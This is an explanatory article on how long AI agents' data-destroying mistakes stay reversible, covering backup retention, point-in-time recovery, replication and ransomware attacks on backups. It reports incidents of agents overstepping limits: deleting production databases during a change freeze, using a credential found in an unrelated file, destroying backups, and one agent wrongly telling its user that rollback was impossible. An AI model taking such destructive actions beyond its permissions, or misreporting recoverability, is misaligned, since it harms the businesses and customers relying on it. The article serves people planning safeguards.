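# Detection latency and the time limit on undoing AI agents' mistakes

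## Why undoing a mistake depends on noticing it in time

Detection latency is the time between when damage starts and when someone who can act on it finds out. It matters for AI agents because many organisations let them act first and rely on reversing mistakes afterwards, but most ways of reversing a mistake stop working after a while. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define an AI agent as an AI system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do with some independence, and acts to reach goals set by its user. In practice, an agent edits files, changes records or runs commands, often over many steps that nobody watches one by one.

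Suppose a company's customer database is full of duplicates, with the same person entered once with a middle initial and once without. On day 0 the company assigns an agent to merge them, and the agent completes 10,000 merges overnight. One merge in 200 joins two different people who share a name, so 50 records now mix up two customers' orders and addresses. The company keeps each nightly backup for 35 days. Monthly statements go out on day 9, some of them to the wrong person, and nobody complains. They go out again on day 39, and on day 40 a customer calls to ask why a stranger's purchases are on the bill. By then the company has erased every backup from before the merges.

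No one involved was reckless. An engineer could have recovered the original records from a backup for 35 days, but no one knew there was a reason to.

### What approval costs and what undo offers

The company could instead have required a person to approve each merge before it took effect. That would mean 10,000 decisions, and it may protect less than it seems to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accept 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The share was about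 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so people may be more careful with systems they care about. Still, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also warns against sending every agent action to a human reviewer, because tired reviewers start approving actions without checking them.

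Undo is the usual alternative to approving an agent's actions in advance. *GoEX* (2024), a design for software that executes an agent's actions, proposed letting an action happen, checking the result, and rolling it back if it is wrong, while limiting the damage it can do in the meantime. Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Compensating Action* describes a similar tradition in business software, an optimistic style of programming that carries out its steps first and reverses them if one fails. It recommends this style where errors are rare or easy to undo. Errors in the agent's merges are both, at least on day 1.

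The recommendation doesn't mention that somebody first has to notice the mistake. Some research on recovery also leaves out detection. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of how an agent can best repair harm, assumes a classifier that already labels the harmful states, in order to separate repair from detection. That is a sensible way to study repair, but the company with the merged records had no such classifier.

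### The forms of undo

Undo can refer to several mechanisms. A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, called a checkpoint when taken during a running computation. A backup is a copy that operators can load back into the application. *Data Integrity*, Google's chapter on how it protects its users' data, distinguishes backups from archives, which operators cannot load back. Soft delete marks data as deleted and hides it from ordinary use, but keeps it recoverable for a set time. The retention period is how long a system keeps deleted items, old versions or backups before erasing them.

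Point-in-time recovery is more precise. The database logs every change, so an operator can restore an older backup and replay the log up to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the agent began. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can use this method to return to any moment since the backup was taken.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state, which may not be enough once an agent has acted on the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) says that an operator can always cut an agent's own context back to an earlier point, but can reverse its changes to the world only in part, depending on the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint plus compensating actions for the steps that have already taken effect. A compensating action, such as refunding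 a wrong charge, offsets an earlier action that cannot be erased. It does not always restore the original state. For example, Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* notes that a customer may not be entitled to a full refund for a cancelled flight.

### The timeline, and a condition

The path from a mistake to its repair has five steps: the damage starts, it becomes visible to anyone who looks, someone notices it, someone understands the cause, and restoration begins. Google has published an unusually full account of one such sequence. In 2012 the company redesigned the software that removed music files from Google Music after users had deleted them. The new version also wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio tracks, affecting 21,000 users.

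| Moment | Customer records (invented) | Google Music, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage starts | Day 0, the merges | 6 February, first run of the new deletion software |
| Damage becomes visible | Day 9, the first wrong statements | Some time before 6 March, as tracks stop playing |
| Someone notices | Day 40, a complaint | 6 March, a user reports skipped tracks; 7 March, an engineer finds data missing |
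| Someone understands the cause | After day 40 | 7 March, the engineer traces the loss to the deletion software |
| Restoring begins | No clean copy left | 8 March |

Detection latency, D, runs from the start of the damage until someone able to act on it knows of it. For Google Music that is 30 days. The user noticed on day 29, but engineers first treated the report as a possible streaming fault. Response time, R, runs from that knowledge to the start of restoring, which was one day. The undo window, W, is the time after an action during which people can still reverse its effects at acceptable cost. Undo can be relied on only if

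D + R ≤ W

or in words, if the time to notice and the time to respond together do not exceed the time for which undo remains possible. R stops when restoring starts because the operators then have the copy they need in hand, and its expiry no longer threatens them. The restoring itself may take much longer. Google had to recall more than 5,000 tapes by truck, and users got their tracks back on 13 March.

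In the customer case, D is 40 days and W is at most 35, so the condition fails even if the company responds instantly. At Google, D + R came to 31 days, and the tapes went back far enough for most of the tracks. About 161,000 others vanished before any backup copied them, so the tapes offered no window for recovering them. Google recovered most of those from the music store's original copies and had to ask users to upload the rest again.

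D is often much larger than the other term on the left. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined 22 incidents in one continuously running agent system and found that detecting a failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. Wu counted only failures that had stayed silent for a while, which biases the ratio upward. But Google's ratio of 30 days to one is in the same range, which suggests that a company that rehearses its restore procedure but does nothing to detect failures sooner is reducing only the smaller term.

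Labeling an action "reversible" or "irreversible" is not enough, because some mistakes can be undone only if somebody notices them in time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* says that the need for detection depends on an action's stakes, its reversibility and what the agent's design allows it to do, and it classes deleting or overwriting data as "irreversible". With soft delete switched on, however, a deletion is reversible for some weeks and irreversible after that.

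### How the window closes

In the simplest case, a mistake can no longer be undone once the saved copies expire. The company's last clean copy, the most recent saved state without the damage, dates from just before the merges, and the retention rule erases it on day 35. This deadline is the easiest to predict because it is written in a configuration file. But a retention period helps only if the backups are running. In Wu's collection, the problem that went unnoticed longest was a backup to an external disk that failed for 60 days.

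The damage can also spread to the copies. From day 0, the nightly job copies the 50 wrong records along with everything else, so by day 40 every backup the company still holds contains them. Copies that update continuously leave even less time, and the chance to undo a mistake can pass without any copy expiring. Google warns that when a database keeps several synchronised replicas, a corrupt row or a mistaken deletion spreads to all of them, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

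Even while a clean copy survives, restoring it discards more legitimate work the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. Customers keep placing orders and changing their addresses, and restoring the whole database erases those changes. To avoid this loss, Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email system that let operators rewind to a point before the damage, repair the fault, and then replay users' logged actions. Few systems keep a log that makes this possible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested the usual alternative, restoring a saved copy, on small text files. It brought back the original contents but lost legitimate later work in both scenarios that included any. They note that in a database, an undo can erase someone's new row and leave everything looking just as it did before the agent acted.

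Finally, downstream effects spread. These are decisions, messages, payments or computations that relied on the damaged result. On day 9, one customer reads another customer's purchases on a statement. An engineer could correct all 50 records that afternoon from the clean backup, which will exist for another 26 days, but the customer would still have read the statement. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Perfect backups meet only the first. Vanlightly's *Remediation* makes the same point about an email sent to the wrong recipient, and adds the case of corrupted data that triggers other systems, such as trading software that places orders based on it.

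The wrong merges therefore have two windows, 35 days for the contents of the records and 9 days for the disclosure. The shorter window applies to the action as a whole, so W is 9 days. An apology or a corrected statement on day 41 is a worthwhile compensating action, but it does not undo the disclosure. Microsoft advises designers to identify such points of no return in advance and to let a workflow reach them only after all critical checks have succeeded.

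### Abrupt loss and slow damage

Some of the best-known accidents with agents were over quickly, and people noticed them quickly. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted founder Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze on changes, then reported what it had done. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but according to Vanlightly, he tried one anyway and got the data back. D was tiny, and the window for undoing the deletion was still open. A small D does not always help. Wang and colleagues record a case in which an agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

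Google calls this kind of loss a "big bang" and contrasts it with a "creeping" one. Its example of a big bang is a million rows of data replaced by ten within a minute, and its example of a creeping loss is ten rows deleted every minute for weeks. Losing a million rows at the second rate takes almost ten weeks, and nothing looks very wrong on any given day. When Google studied 19 of its own data recovery efforts, the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software had gone into use.

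Agents can also do this kind of slow damage. A customer record merged by mistake still has a name, an address and a list of orders, so it looks like any other record. Gradual misconfiguration is just as easy to miss. In one of Wu's incidents, a component could not find a settings file and ran without its filter for five days. It logged the problem, but nobody read the entry. Operators can't count on the agent to report a problem either. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a set of experiments on agents whose tools malfunction, found that agents are worst at handling faults that produce no error message, and that these are the ones that reach the user as confident output.

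When damage is slow, even its starting point may be unclear. The Google Music fault depended on the timing of two stages of the deletion process. It had become more likely as the service grew, and the redesign made it more likely still. The new software first ran on 6 February, but the old version may already have deleted an occasional track by mistake. If nobody knows when the damage began, D is unknown, and so is which backup is the last clean one. Responders then have to find out, which lengthens R.

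Anyone deciding whether an agent's action can safely rely on undo has these questions to answer:

1. How long does each available form of undo last?
2. Will the saved copies still be free of the damage when someone needs them?
3. How long do intruders in computer networks, who hide on purpose, go unnoticed?
4. How long do faulty processors and disks corrupt data before anyone sees it?
5. How often do errors in spreadsheets and analyses surface only after people have acted on them?
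6. How long do agents' own mistakes stay hidden?
7. How long do bugs and security flaws survive in code that AI has written?
8. How much can an agent do before a person notices?
9. Given all this, how likely is it that D + R will fit inside W?
10. What would help people notice sooner?
11. How can an organisation keep older states for longer, and repair damage that it finds late?
12. When is approval beforehand the better choice?
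13. How strong is the evidence behind each of these answers?

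## How long each form of undo lasts

Cloud databases and storage services typically keep old or deleted data for about a week unless someone changes the settings, and office software keeps it for one to three months. An agent often has less time to undo a mistake, because the commands it uses skip some of the protection a person gets on screen. An ordinary delay can last longer than a week. In *Recovering Cloud SQL Database Deleted 9 Days Ago with 7-Day Backup Retention*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks for help recovering a database deleted nine days earlier. One reply suggests looking for manually exported copies, since those don't expire automatically.

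### What each mechanism keeps

A recycle bin is the simplest form of soft delete. When someone deletes a file through the interface of SharePoint, Microsoft's document store for organisations, Microsoft keeps it in the site's recycle bin for 93 days. Google Drive keeps deleted files in its trash for 30 days, according to Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions*. Fordham University's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive* gives the same figure for personal accounts on OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

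A 93-day recycle bin keeps an item for 93 days after someone deletes it, as it was when deleted. This gives people 93 days to notice a wrong deletion, but the bin can't undo earlier changes to the item's contents. If an agent scrambles the figures in a price list on day 0 and a colleague deletes the useless file on day 60, the bin will hold the file until day 153, but only in its scrambled form.

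Version history protects a file's contents by storing each change as a new version and keeping the earlier ones. In S3, Amazon's storage service, overwriting an object leaves the old version in place, and deleting it only adds a marker that hides it. Versioning in S3 is off until the customer enables it. Some systems also keep fewer versions as they age. Under SharePoint's automatic setting, Microsoft keeps up to 500 versions from the first 30 days, then one an hour until day 60, one a day until day 180 and one a week after that. Someone who discovers on day 100 that an agent spoiled a file can restore a version from the start of a day, but perhaps not the one from just before the agent's edit.

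Point-in-time recovery, the usual method for databases, relies on several kinds of backup. For its managed database service, Azure SQL, Microsoft makes a full backup every week, a differential backup (everything that has changed since the last full one) every 12 or 24 hours, and a log backup about every ten minutes. If an agent starts damaging records at 14:00 on a Thursday, the service can restore the last full backup, add that morning's differential and replay the log up to 13:59, as long as all the backups it needs are intact.

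The log often expires before the backups do. On the Enterprise edition of Cloud SQL, Google's equivalent service, customers can keep daily backups for up to 365 days but logs for at most seven. Twenty days after the damage, an operator can still restore the last daily backup made before it, but can't restore the database to a chosen minute. Google Cloud warns that customers who set retention to seven days of logs and seven backups will have between six and seven days of logs, because it purges logs once a day. It recommends keeping one more backup than the number of days of logs.

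Scheduled snapshots have no log of the changes made between them, so restoring one loses everything since it was taken. Azure SQL's long-term backups work this way. Microsoft makes them no more than once a week, so restoring one can erase up to a week of legitimate work, even if people notice the damage immediately.

Data warehouses, which are databases built for analysis, offer more convenient access to earlier data. When data changes in BigQuery, Google's warehouse, the system writes a new version of the affected storage block and keeps the old one for a while. Users can then query a table as it was at an earlier moment, according to Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe*. Snowflake, a competing warehouse, can also show a table as it was just before a particular command ran, according to Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*. That is useful after an agent's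 mistake, as long as someone recorded which commands the agent ran.

Git, the standard software for tracking versions of code, has a similar feature. Its reflog is a local record of where each branch has pointed, so a programmer can use it to recover work that an agent committed and then discarded, but not edits that nobody committed.

### Defaults and maximums

Defaults are often far below the maximum a service allows. RDS, Amazon's managed database service, can keep backups for up to 35 days, according to AWS's *Backup retention period*, but the default is one or seven days. For SharePoint, Microsoft's *Set default organization version limits for new document libraries and OneDrive accounts* gives a default of 500 versions with no time limit, and Office 365 for IT Pros (2023) put the maximum at 50,000. Of the other entries in the table, Google's *Manage file revisions* covers files such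 as PDFs and Excel workbooks, but not Google's own Docs and Sheets, and Microsoft's *Restore your OneDrive* covers a feature that lets subscribers return an entire drive to an earlier moment.

| Provider | What it keeps | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | RDS databases | 7 days if created on screen, 1 day if created by command | 35 days |
| Microsoft | Azure SQL databases | 7 days | 35 days; 10 years for long-term backups |
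| Google Cloud | Cloud SQL databases, Enterprise edition | 7 days | 7 days for any chosen moment; 365 days for standard daily backups |
| AWS | Old versions of S3 objects | Off | No time limit unless the customer sets one |
| Google Cloud | Deleted or overwritten objects in Cloud Storage | 7 days | 90 days |
| Google Cloud | BigQuery tables | 7 days, then 7 more through support | The same |
| Snowflake | Snowflake tables | 1 day | 90 days on the Enterprise edition |
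| Google | Old versions of files in Drive | 30 days or 100 versions | No time limit for up to 200 pinned versions |
| Office 365 for IT Pros | Old versions of files in SharePoint | 500 versions | 50,000 versions |
| Microsoft | SharePoint recycle bin | 93 days | 93 days |
| Microsoft | A whole OneDrive | 30 days | 30 days |
| Git | Reflog | 90 days; 30 days for commits no longer on the branch | No limit |
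| GitHub | Deleted code repositories | 90 days | 90 days |
| Google | Gmail trash | 30 days | 30 days |

Providers change these numbers, and customers change their own settings, so an operator should check the current value on the system the agent will act on.

The extra recovery periods that some providers offer are harder to use than the ordinary ones. Snowflake's Fail-safe adds seven days for permanent tables, but customers can't query the data during that time (*Storage Costs for Time Travel and Fail-safe*). In BigQuery's reserve period, customers must ask Google's support staff for access and finish the recovery before the seven days end. Copying a very large table may time out and take several attempts, so R for BigQuery's reserve period has to include the time needed to restore the data, not just the time until the restore starts.

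### Windows that close after a number of changes

Google normally keeps an old version of a Drive file for 30 days, but it may delete the version sooner once the file has 100 of them. If a file keeps N versions and someone saves it every s minutes, its history covers N × s minutes, or the time limit if that is shorter. A person who saves a workbook four times a day takes 25 days to produce 100 versions, and so barely notices the limit. An agent that saves it every five minutes gets

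100 × 5 = 500 minutes

or 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the agent starts at ten in the evening and spoils the workbook with its first save, Google may have deleted the last clean version by about 6:20 the next morning, before anyone has arrived at work.

SharePoint's default of 500 versions would last the same agent just under 42 hours. According to Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive*, versions over the limit don't go to the recycle bin. S3 has no such limit by default, but customers who want to save on storage can choose how many old versions to keep, up to 100, and AWS permanently deletes the rest.

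A storage limit can also cut short the time available for recovery. SharePoint's second-stage recycle bin holds items that people remove from the first, and when it is full, Microsoft deletes the oldest items to make room for new ones. An agent clearing out large folders could therefore push out files that a person had deleted earlier and still expected to recover.

### Less protection for software than for people

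Most agents use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that programs send to a service in place of clicks on a screen. Several services offer less protection for changes made this way. A person who deletes a SharePoint file in a browser has 93 days to retrieve it from the recycle bin, and Microsoft keeps its own backups for another 14 days. The API has one command that sends a file to the recycle bin and another that deletes it without putting it there. After the second command, only the 14 days of backups remain, from which Microsoft's support staff can restore a whole site or subsite.

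In Google's services, too, deleting an item is different from moving it to the trash. According to Google, the Drive API's delete command removes a file without moving it to the trash, and if the target is a folder, it also deletes everything inside that the user owns. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete* warns that the equivalent Gmail command cannot be undone and recommends the trash command instead. In S3 with version history turned on, an ordinary delete request only hides an object, but a request that names a version permanently removes that version.

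New systems can also start with weaker protection. Amazon's one-day default applies to databases created through the API or the command line. Google Cloud's *Configure point-in-time recovery (PITR)* states that automated backups are on by default for Cloud SQL databases created in the web console, but that users of the command line, the API or Terraform (a tool that sets up cloud systems from written files) must turn them on. An agent that creates a database in one of these ways without considering backups may leave it with none. Agents that operate a browser the way a person does get the same recycle bin and defaults as human users, so this doesn't apply to them.

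### Settings the agent can shorten

An agent with administrator rights can shorten many of these windows, and it might have a good reason to. For example, Microsoft advises customers who want to spend less on backup storage to reduce the retention period to the minimum they need, and an agent assigned to lower a cloud bill might follow that advice.

How much harm this does depends on whether the new setting applies to copies that already exist. Snowflake applies it to existing history, so if someone reduces a table's retention period from ten days to one, the customer loses access to the history from days two to ten once a background process moves it. Google Cloud Storage applies a change only to later deletions, so a file deleted under a seven-day policy stays recoverable for seven days even if an agent then switches the policy off. BigQuery treats deleted tables the same way. In both Google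 services, an operator who discovers a deletion also can't lengthen its recovery window.

Some changes are easier to notice than others. On RDS, setting the retention period to zero turns off automated backups and causes an outage, which someone will probably notice. AWS doesn't warn of an outage when describing a reduction from 35 days to one. On Cloud SQL, a single command turns off point-in-time recovery. SharePoint's settings screen doesn't let users keep fewer than 100 versions or delete them before they are 30 days old. The API allows both, though Microsoft advises against it because data could be lost. Snowflake has a better safeguard, a minimum retention period that account administrators can set and that overrides any lower value on a particular table. It works only if the agent doesn't have account administrator rights.

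### Restoring one record

A backup well within its retention period can still be awkward to use, because many services restore only in large units. AWS's *Introduction to backups* notes that an RDS snapshot covers an entire database server, including all the databases on it. Azure SQL restores to a new database next to the old one. For the company with 50 wrongly merged customer records, an engineer would have to restore everything into a second database, find the 50 originals there and copy them back by hand. This is feasible for so few records, provided someone knows which ones were merged.

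OneDrive's restore is less selective. A user picks the earliest activity to undo, and Microsoft automatically selects everything that happened after it. The user can't undo an agent's changes from Tuesday and keep a colleague's from Wednesday in the same operation, but can still restore individual files from their version histories. BigQuery can't restore a single partition (a section of a large table), but its users can query the old state and copy out the rows they want. When a service restores everything at once, the loss of later work can make W much shorter than the retention period.

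### Messages and payments

Other organisations set some of the time limits on undoing an action, and the company running the agent can't extend them. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for 5 seconds by default and 30 at most. After that, the message is in the recipient's mailbox, and deleting the sender's copy doesn't remove it.

Some payments can be undone for longer, but under more conditions. Nacha, which writes the rules for the main US bank-to-bank transfer network, lets the sender submit a reversal within five banking days after settlement, but only for certain errors, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive gives payers eight weeks to request a refund of a direct debit, a payment that the recipient collects. Under the same directive, a payer generally can't revoke an ordinary transfer once the bank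 has received the order. If an agent in Europe pays an invoice twice by transfer, the company has to ask the supplier to send the money back.

### Listing the windows for one action

To find W for a particular action, an operator can start by writing down everything the action changes, including messages and payments. For each change, the operator then lists every facility that could reverse it and checks four things: whether it covers the exact command the agent uses, when its clock starts, whether it runs out by days, number or size, and who can shorten it. Where several facilities cover the same change, the longest window counts. Across all the changes, the shortest one does:

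W = the minimum, over all changes, of the longest window available for that change

Suppose an agent updates a company's prices overnight. It saves an Excel price list in Google Drive every five minutes, moves last year's lists to the trash, overwrites a price table in Snowflake and emails the new list to customers from Gmail. All settings are at their defaults, and the company doesn't rely on Snowflake's reserve period.

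| Change | Longest window | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Email to customers | 5 seconds | Gmail sends the message |
| Price list in Drive | 8 hours 20 minutes | The file reaches 100 versions |
| Price table in Snowflake | 1 day | The retention period ends |
| Old lists in the trash | 30 days | Google empties the trash |

W for the whole job is 5 seconds. If the agent only drafts the email and a person sends it after checking the prices, W for the agent's part rises to 8 hours and 20 minutes. If someone also pins the clean version of the price list before the agent starts, the limit rises to Snowflake's one day. Paying for a longer retention period in Snowflake before taking these two steps would not have increased W.

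## When damage spreads into the backups

A retention period gives an operator time only if the saved copy still exists and is undamaged when someone needs it. Some copies pick up every change to the original, including damage, and others are lost along with it, yet organisations that hold several copies of the same data often count all of them as protection.

### Copies that repeat the mistake

Replication keeps a second database identical to the first, so that a service can carry on if the first machine breaks. The main database sends every change to the replica, which usually applies it within seconds. This doesn't protect against wrong instructions. When an agent merges the records of two customers who share a name, the replica receives that change too and ends up with the same mixed-up record.

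Replicas in another region don't help if someone deletes the whole account. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, including the data the fund had replicated across regions. The fund recovered because it also kept backups elsewhere, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*.

File sync spreads damage to documents in the same way. A sync program keeps a folder identical on a laptop, an office computer and a cloud service. If an agent deletes a file on the laptop, the program deletes it from the cloud folder and from every other device as it connects. If malicious software encrypts the file, the program uploads the encrypted version and copies it to the other devices. The user can sometimes recover the original from the provider's trash or version history. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue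 AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described how Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes, which Baude later recovered through Dropbox. Syncing alone would have spread the deletion, so the notes presumably came from Dropbox's store of deleted files.

Scheduled backups are slower to go bad, because the clean copies disappear only as they expire. Railway, a cloud hosting company, offers three schedules in Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. If damage starts on day 0, the last clean copy on each schedule expires as follows:

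| Schedule | Railway keeps each copy for | Last clean copy expires |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | Day 5 to 6 |
| Weekly | 1 month | Day 23 to 30 |
| Monthly | 3 months | Day 60 to 90 |

The ranges arise because the last clean copy already has some age when the damage starts. On the monthly schedule it could be almost 30 days old by then, which leaves only 60 of its 90 days. An operator should therefore plan on the lower figure:

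guaranteed clean period = retention period − time between copies

The company that discovered its wrong merges on day 40 would still have had a clean monthly copy under this scheme. That copy could be up to 70 days old, which is tolerable for looking up 50 customer records but not for restoring the whole database.

Railway also deletes all newer backups when a customer restores an older one. A customer who doesn't know when the damage began should start with the newest backup that might be clean and work backwards, because restoring a very old one first would delete any newer clean backups.

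### The PocketOS deletion

The nine-second deletion that Wang and colleagues record happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data.

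To do this, the agent used a token, a key that lets software act on an account, which it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent assumed its command would affect only the staging environment, but the volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so one command deleted the database and its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

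Crane noticed almost at once and contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, rental offices had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the PocketOS database but were still in the payment system, which kept billing them.

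Railway did have another copy. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on screen. On Sunday Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, whose team then restored the data within 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. So D was at most ten minutes and R was about two days, nearly all of it spent reaching someone who knew about the copy and could use it. In the meantime, the rental firms went through Saturday without their records.

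Customers can't rely on a hidden copy like this one. Ten days before the deletion, another customer asked Railway for help after overwriting three months of data. In mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), *Volume accidentally overwritten*, Railway's support bot replied that the company had no snapshots beyond those customers set up themselves. The bot may have been wrong, but a customer with an ordinary support ticket had no way to find out.

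Until that week, someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and also delays deleting the backups. With this change, Crane could have reversed the agent's command himself on Friday afternoon. The delay helps less when nobody checks the database over the weekend, since a deletion at six on Friday evening becomes final at six on Sunday evening.

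The delay also doesn't cover wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it. Before the PocketOS incident, a customer had asked about this risk in tlonny's *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Railway's guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A reply in muckenhammer-create (2026), *Production Data Loss*, written about two weeks after the change, offers the 48-hour grace period only to customers who deleted their volume.

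### Snapshots that disappear with the database

Amazon's database service handles backups differently from Railway, but one of its customers lost them in much the same way. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (written as alexeyondata). Terraform, the tool Grigorev used to set up cloud systems, keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. In February 2026 Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left that file on the old one, so when Claude Code ran Terraform, the tool had no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates.

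Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the new state file with the old one describing the live platform. The agent then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, and Grigorev let it run. The command deleted everything listed in the old state file, including a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

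Grigorev noticed quickly because the website was down. The event log confirmed that AWS had made a snapshot at two that morning, but the console no longer showed any. The deletion request covered the snapshots as well as the database, so the retention period didn't protect them. Grigorev paid for a faster support plan, which added about 10% to the monthly bill. AWS staff then found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

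AWS and Railway each restored a customer's data from a copy that the customer couldn't see. These two cases are weak evidence of how often such recoveries succeed, because customers whose provider found no copy have less reason to write a detailed account.

### Backups that had already failed

When GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost its main database on 31 January 2017, it had four kinds of copy to look for. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why three of them were unusable. One was a replica that had fallen behind, so engineers had emptied it to copy the main database over again. When the copying seemed to hang, an engineer tried to empty the replica's data directory once more but ran the command on the main database. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

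The staff then looked for the daily export they believed was going to Amazon's storage service, and found nothing there. The export program was built for version 9.2 of PostgreSQL, but the database ran version 9.6, so every run had ended in an error. The system sent an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the right authentication. GitLab had also never switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because the staff assumed the other backups were enough.

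That left the snapshots GitLab used to fill its testing environment. The routine one was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer happened to have made another for an unrelated test about six hours before the accident. GitLab restored that one and lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts from the hours in between. Copying the data back took around 18 hours, because the testing environment ran on cheap, slow disks.

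A backup job that fails silently, like the one in Wu's collection, has its own detection latency, which often lasts until somebody needs the backup. GitLab traced its backup failure to nobody being responsible for testing the restore procedure. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described a loss that looks similar. An agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to cut the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

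### Attacks on backups

Ransomware groups encrypt an organisation's data and demand money to unlock it. A victim with a working backup has less reason to pay, so the groups try to destroy the backups too. Kutscher (2026) calls this "recovery denial" in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review of cases handled by Google's incident response firm Mandiant, and reports that several prolific groups practised it in 2025. They created administrator accounts for themselves and deleted backups from cloud storage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) adds that attackers first map where the backups are. On companies' own servers, they have also disconnected systems from the backup software and encrypted local recovery points.

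Neither document gives the share of attacks that reached the backups. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), which also draws on Mandiant's cases, reports that attackers tried to steal passwords from the backup product Veeam in about 10% of ransomware intrusions in 2025. Attacks on backups in general must be more common, because this figure covers only one product and one method.

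Estimates of how many victims can restore their data differ widely. Sadayappan and colleagues quote figures from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, on victims who managed to restore from backup. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveys organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees and counts those that used backups to recover encrypted data. Sophos asks each year about the previous 12 months, so each report's figures mostly cover the year before it.

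| Year of most attacks | Unit 42, restored from backup | Sophos, used backups |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11% | 70% |
| 2023 | About 28% | 68% |
| 2024 | Nearly half | 54% |
| 2025 | No figure | 66% |

Unit 42's figures would be too low for victims in general, because companies are more likely to call in incident responders when they can't recover by themselves. Sophos's figures are probably too high as a measure of successful restoration, because they include victims who got back only some data from a backup. Respondents could give more than one answer, and in the latest survey 48% of the 1,214 whose data was encrypted had paid a ransom. Only 2% got nothing back. Google, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos all sell protection against these attacks and benefit when readers take the threat seriously. Even on the most favourable of these figures, about three victims in ten didn't use backups to recover.

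Ransomware groups rely on administrator rights, which some agents also have. The attackers' methods therefore show what an agent could destroy by mistake.

### Checks before relying on a copy

An operator should first find out whether the agent's credentials can delete the backups. These include any credentials the agent could find, so the operator needs to search the files it can read for stored tokens and look up what each one permits. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. It is safer to test this directly than to rely on either description, by creating a throwaway database with a backup and trying to delete both with the agent's credentials.

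The copies should also be in a separate account with its own logins. Kutscher recommends taking backup systems out of the directory that controls a company's ordinary logins, so that one compromised administrator account can't open both the backups and the company's other systems. Railway's guide suggests a nightly export to a storage bucket, either at Railway or at another provider. Another provider is the better choice here, because the token at PocketOS gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

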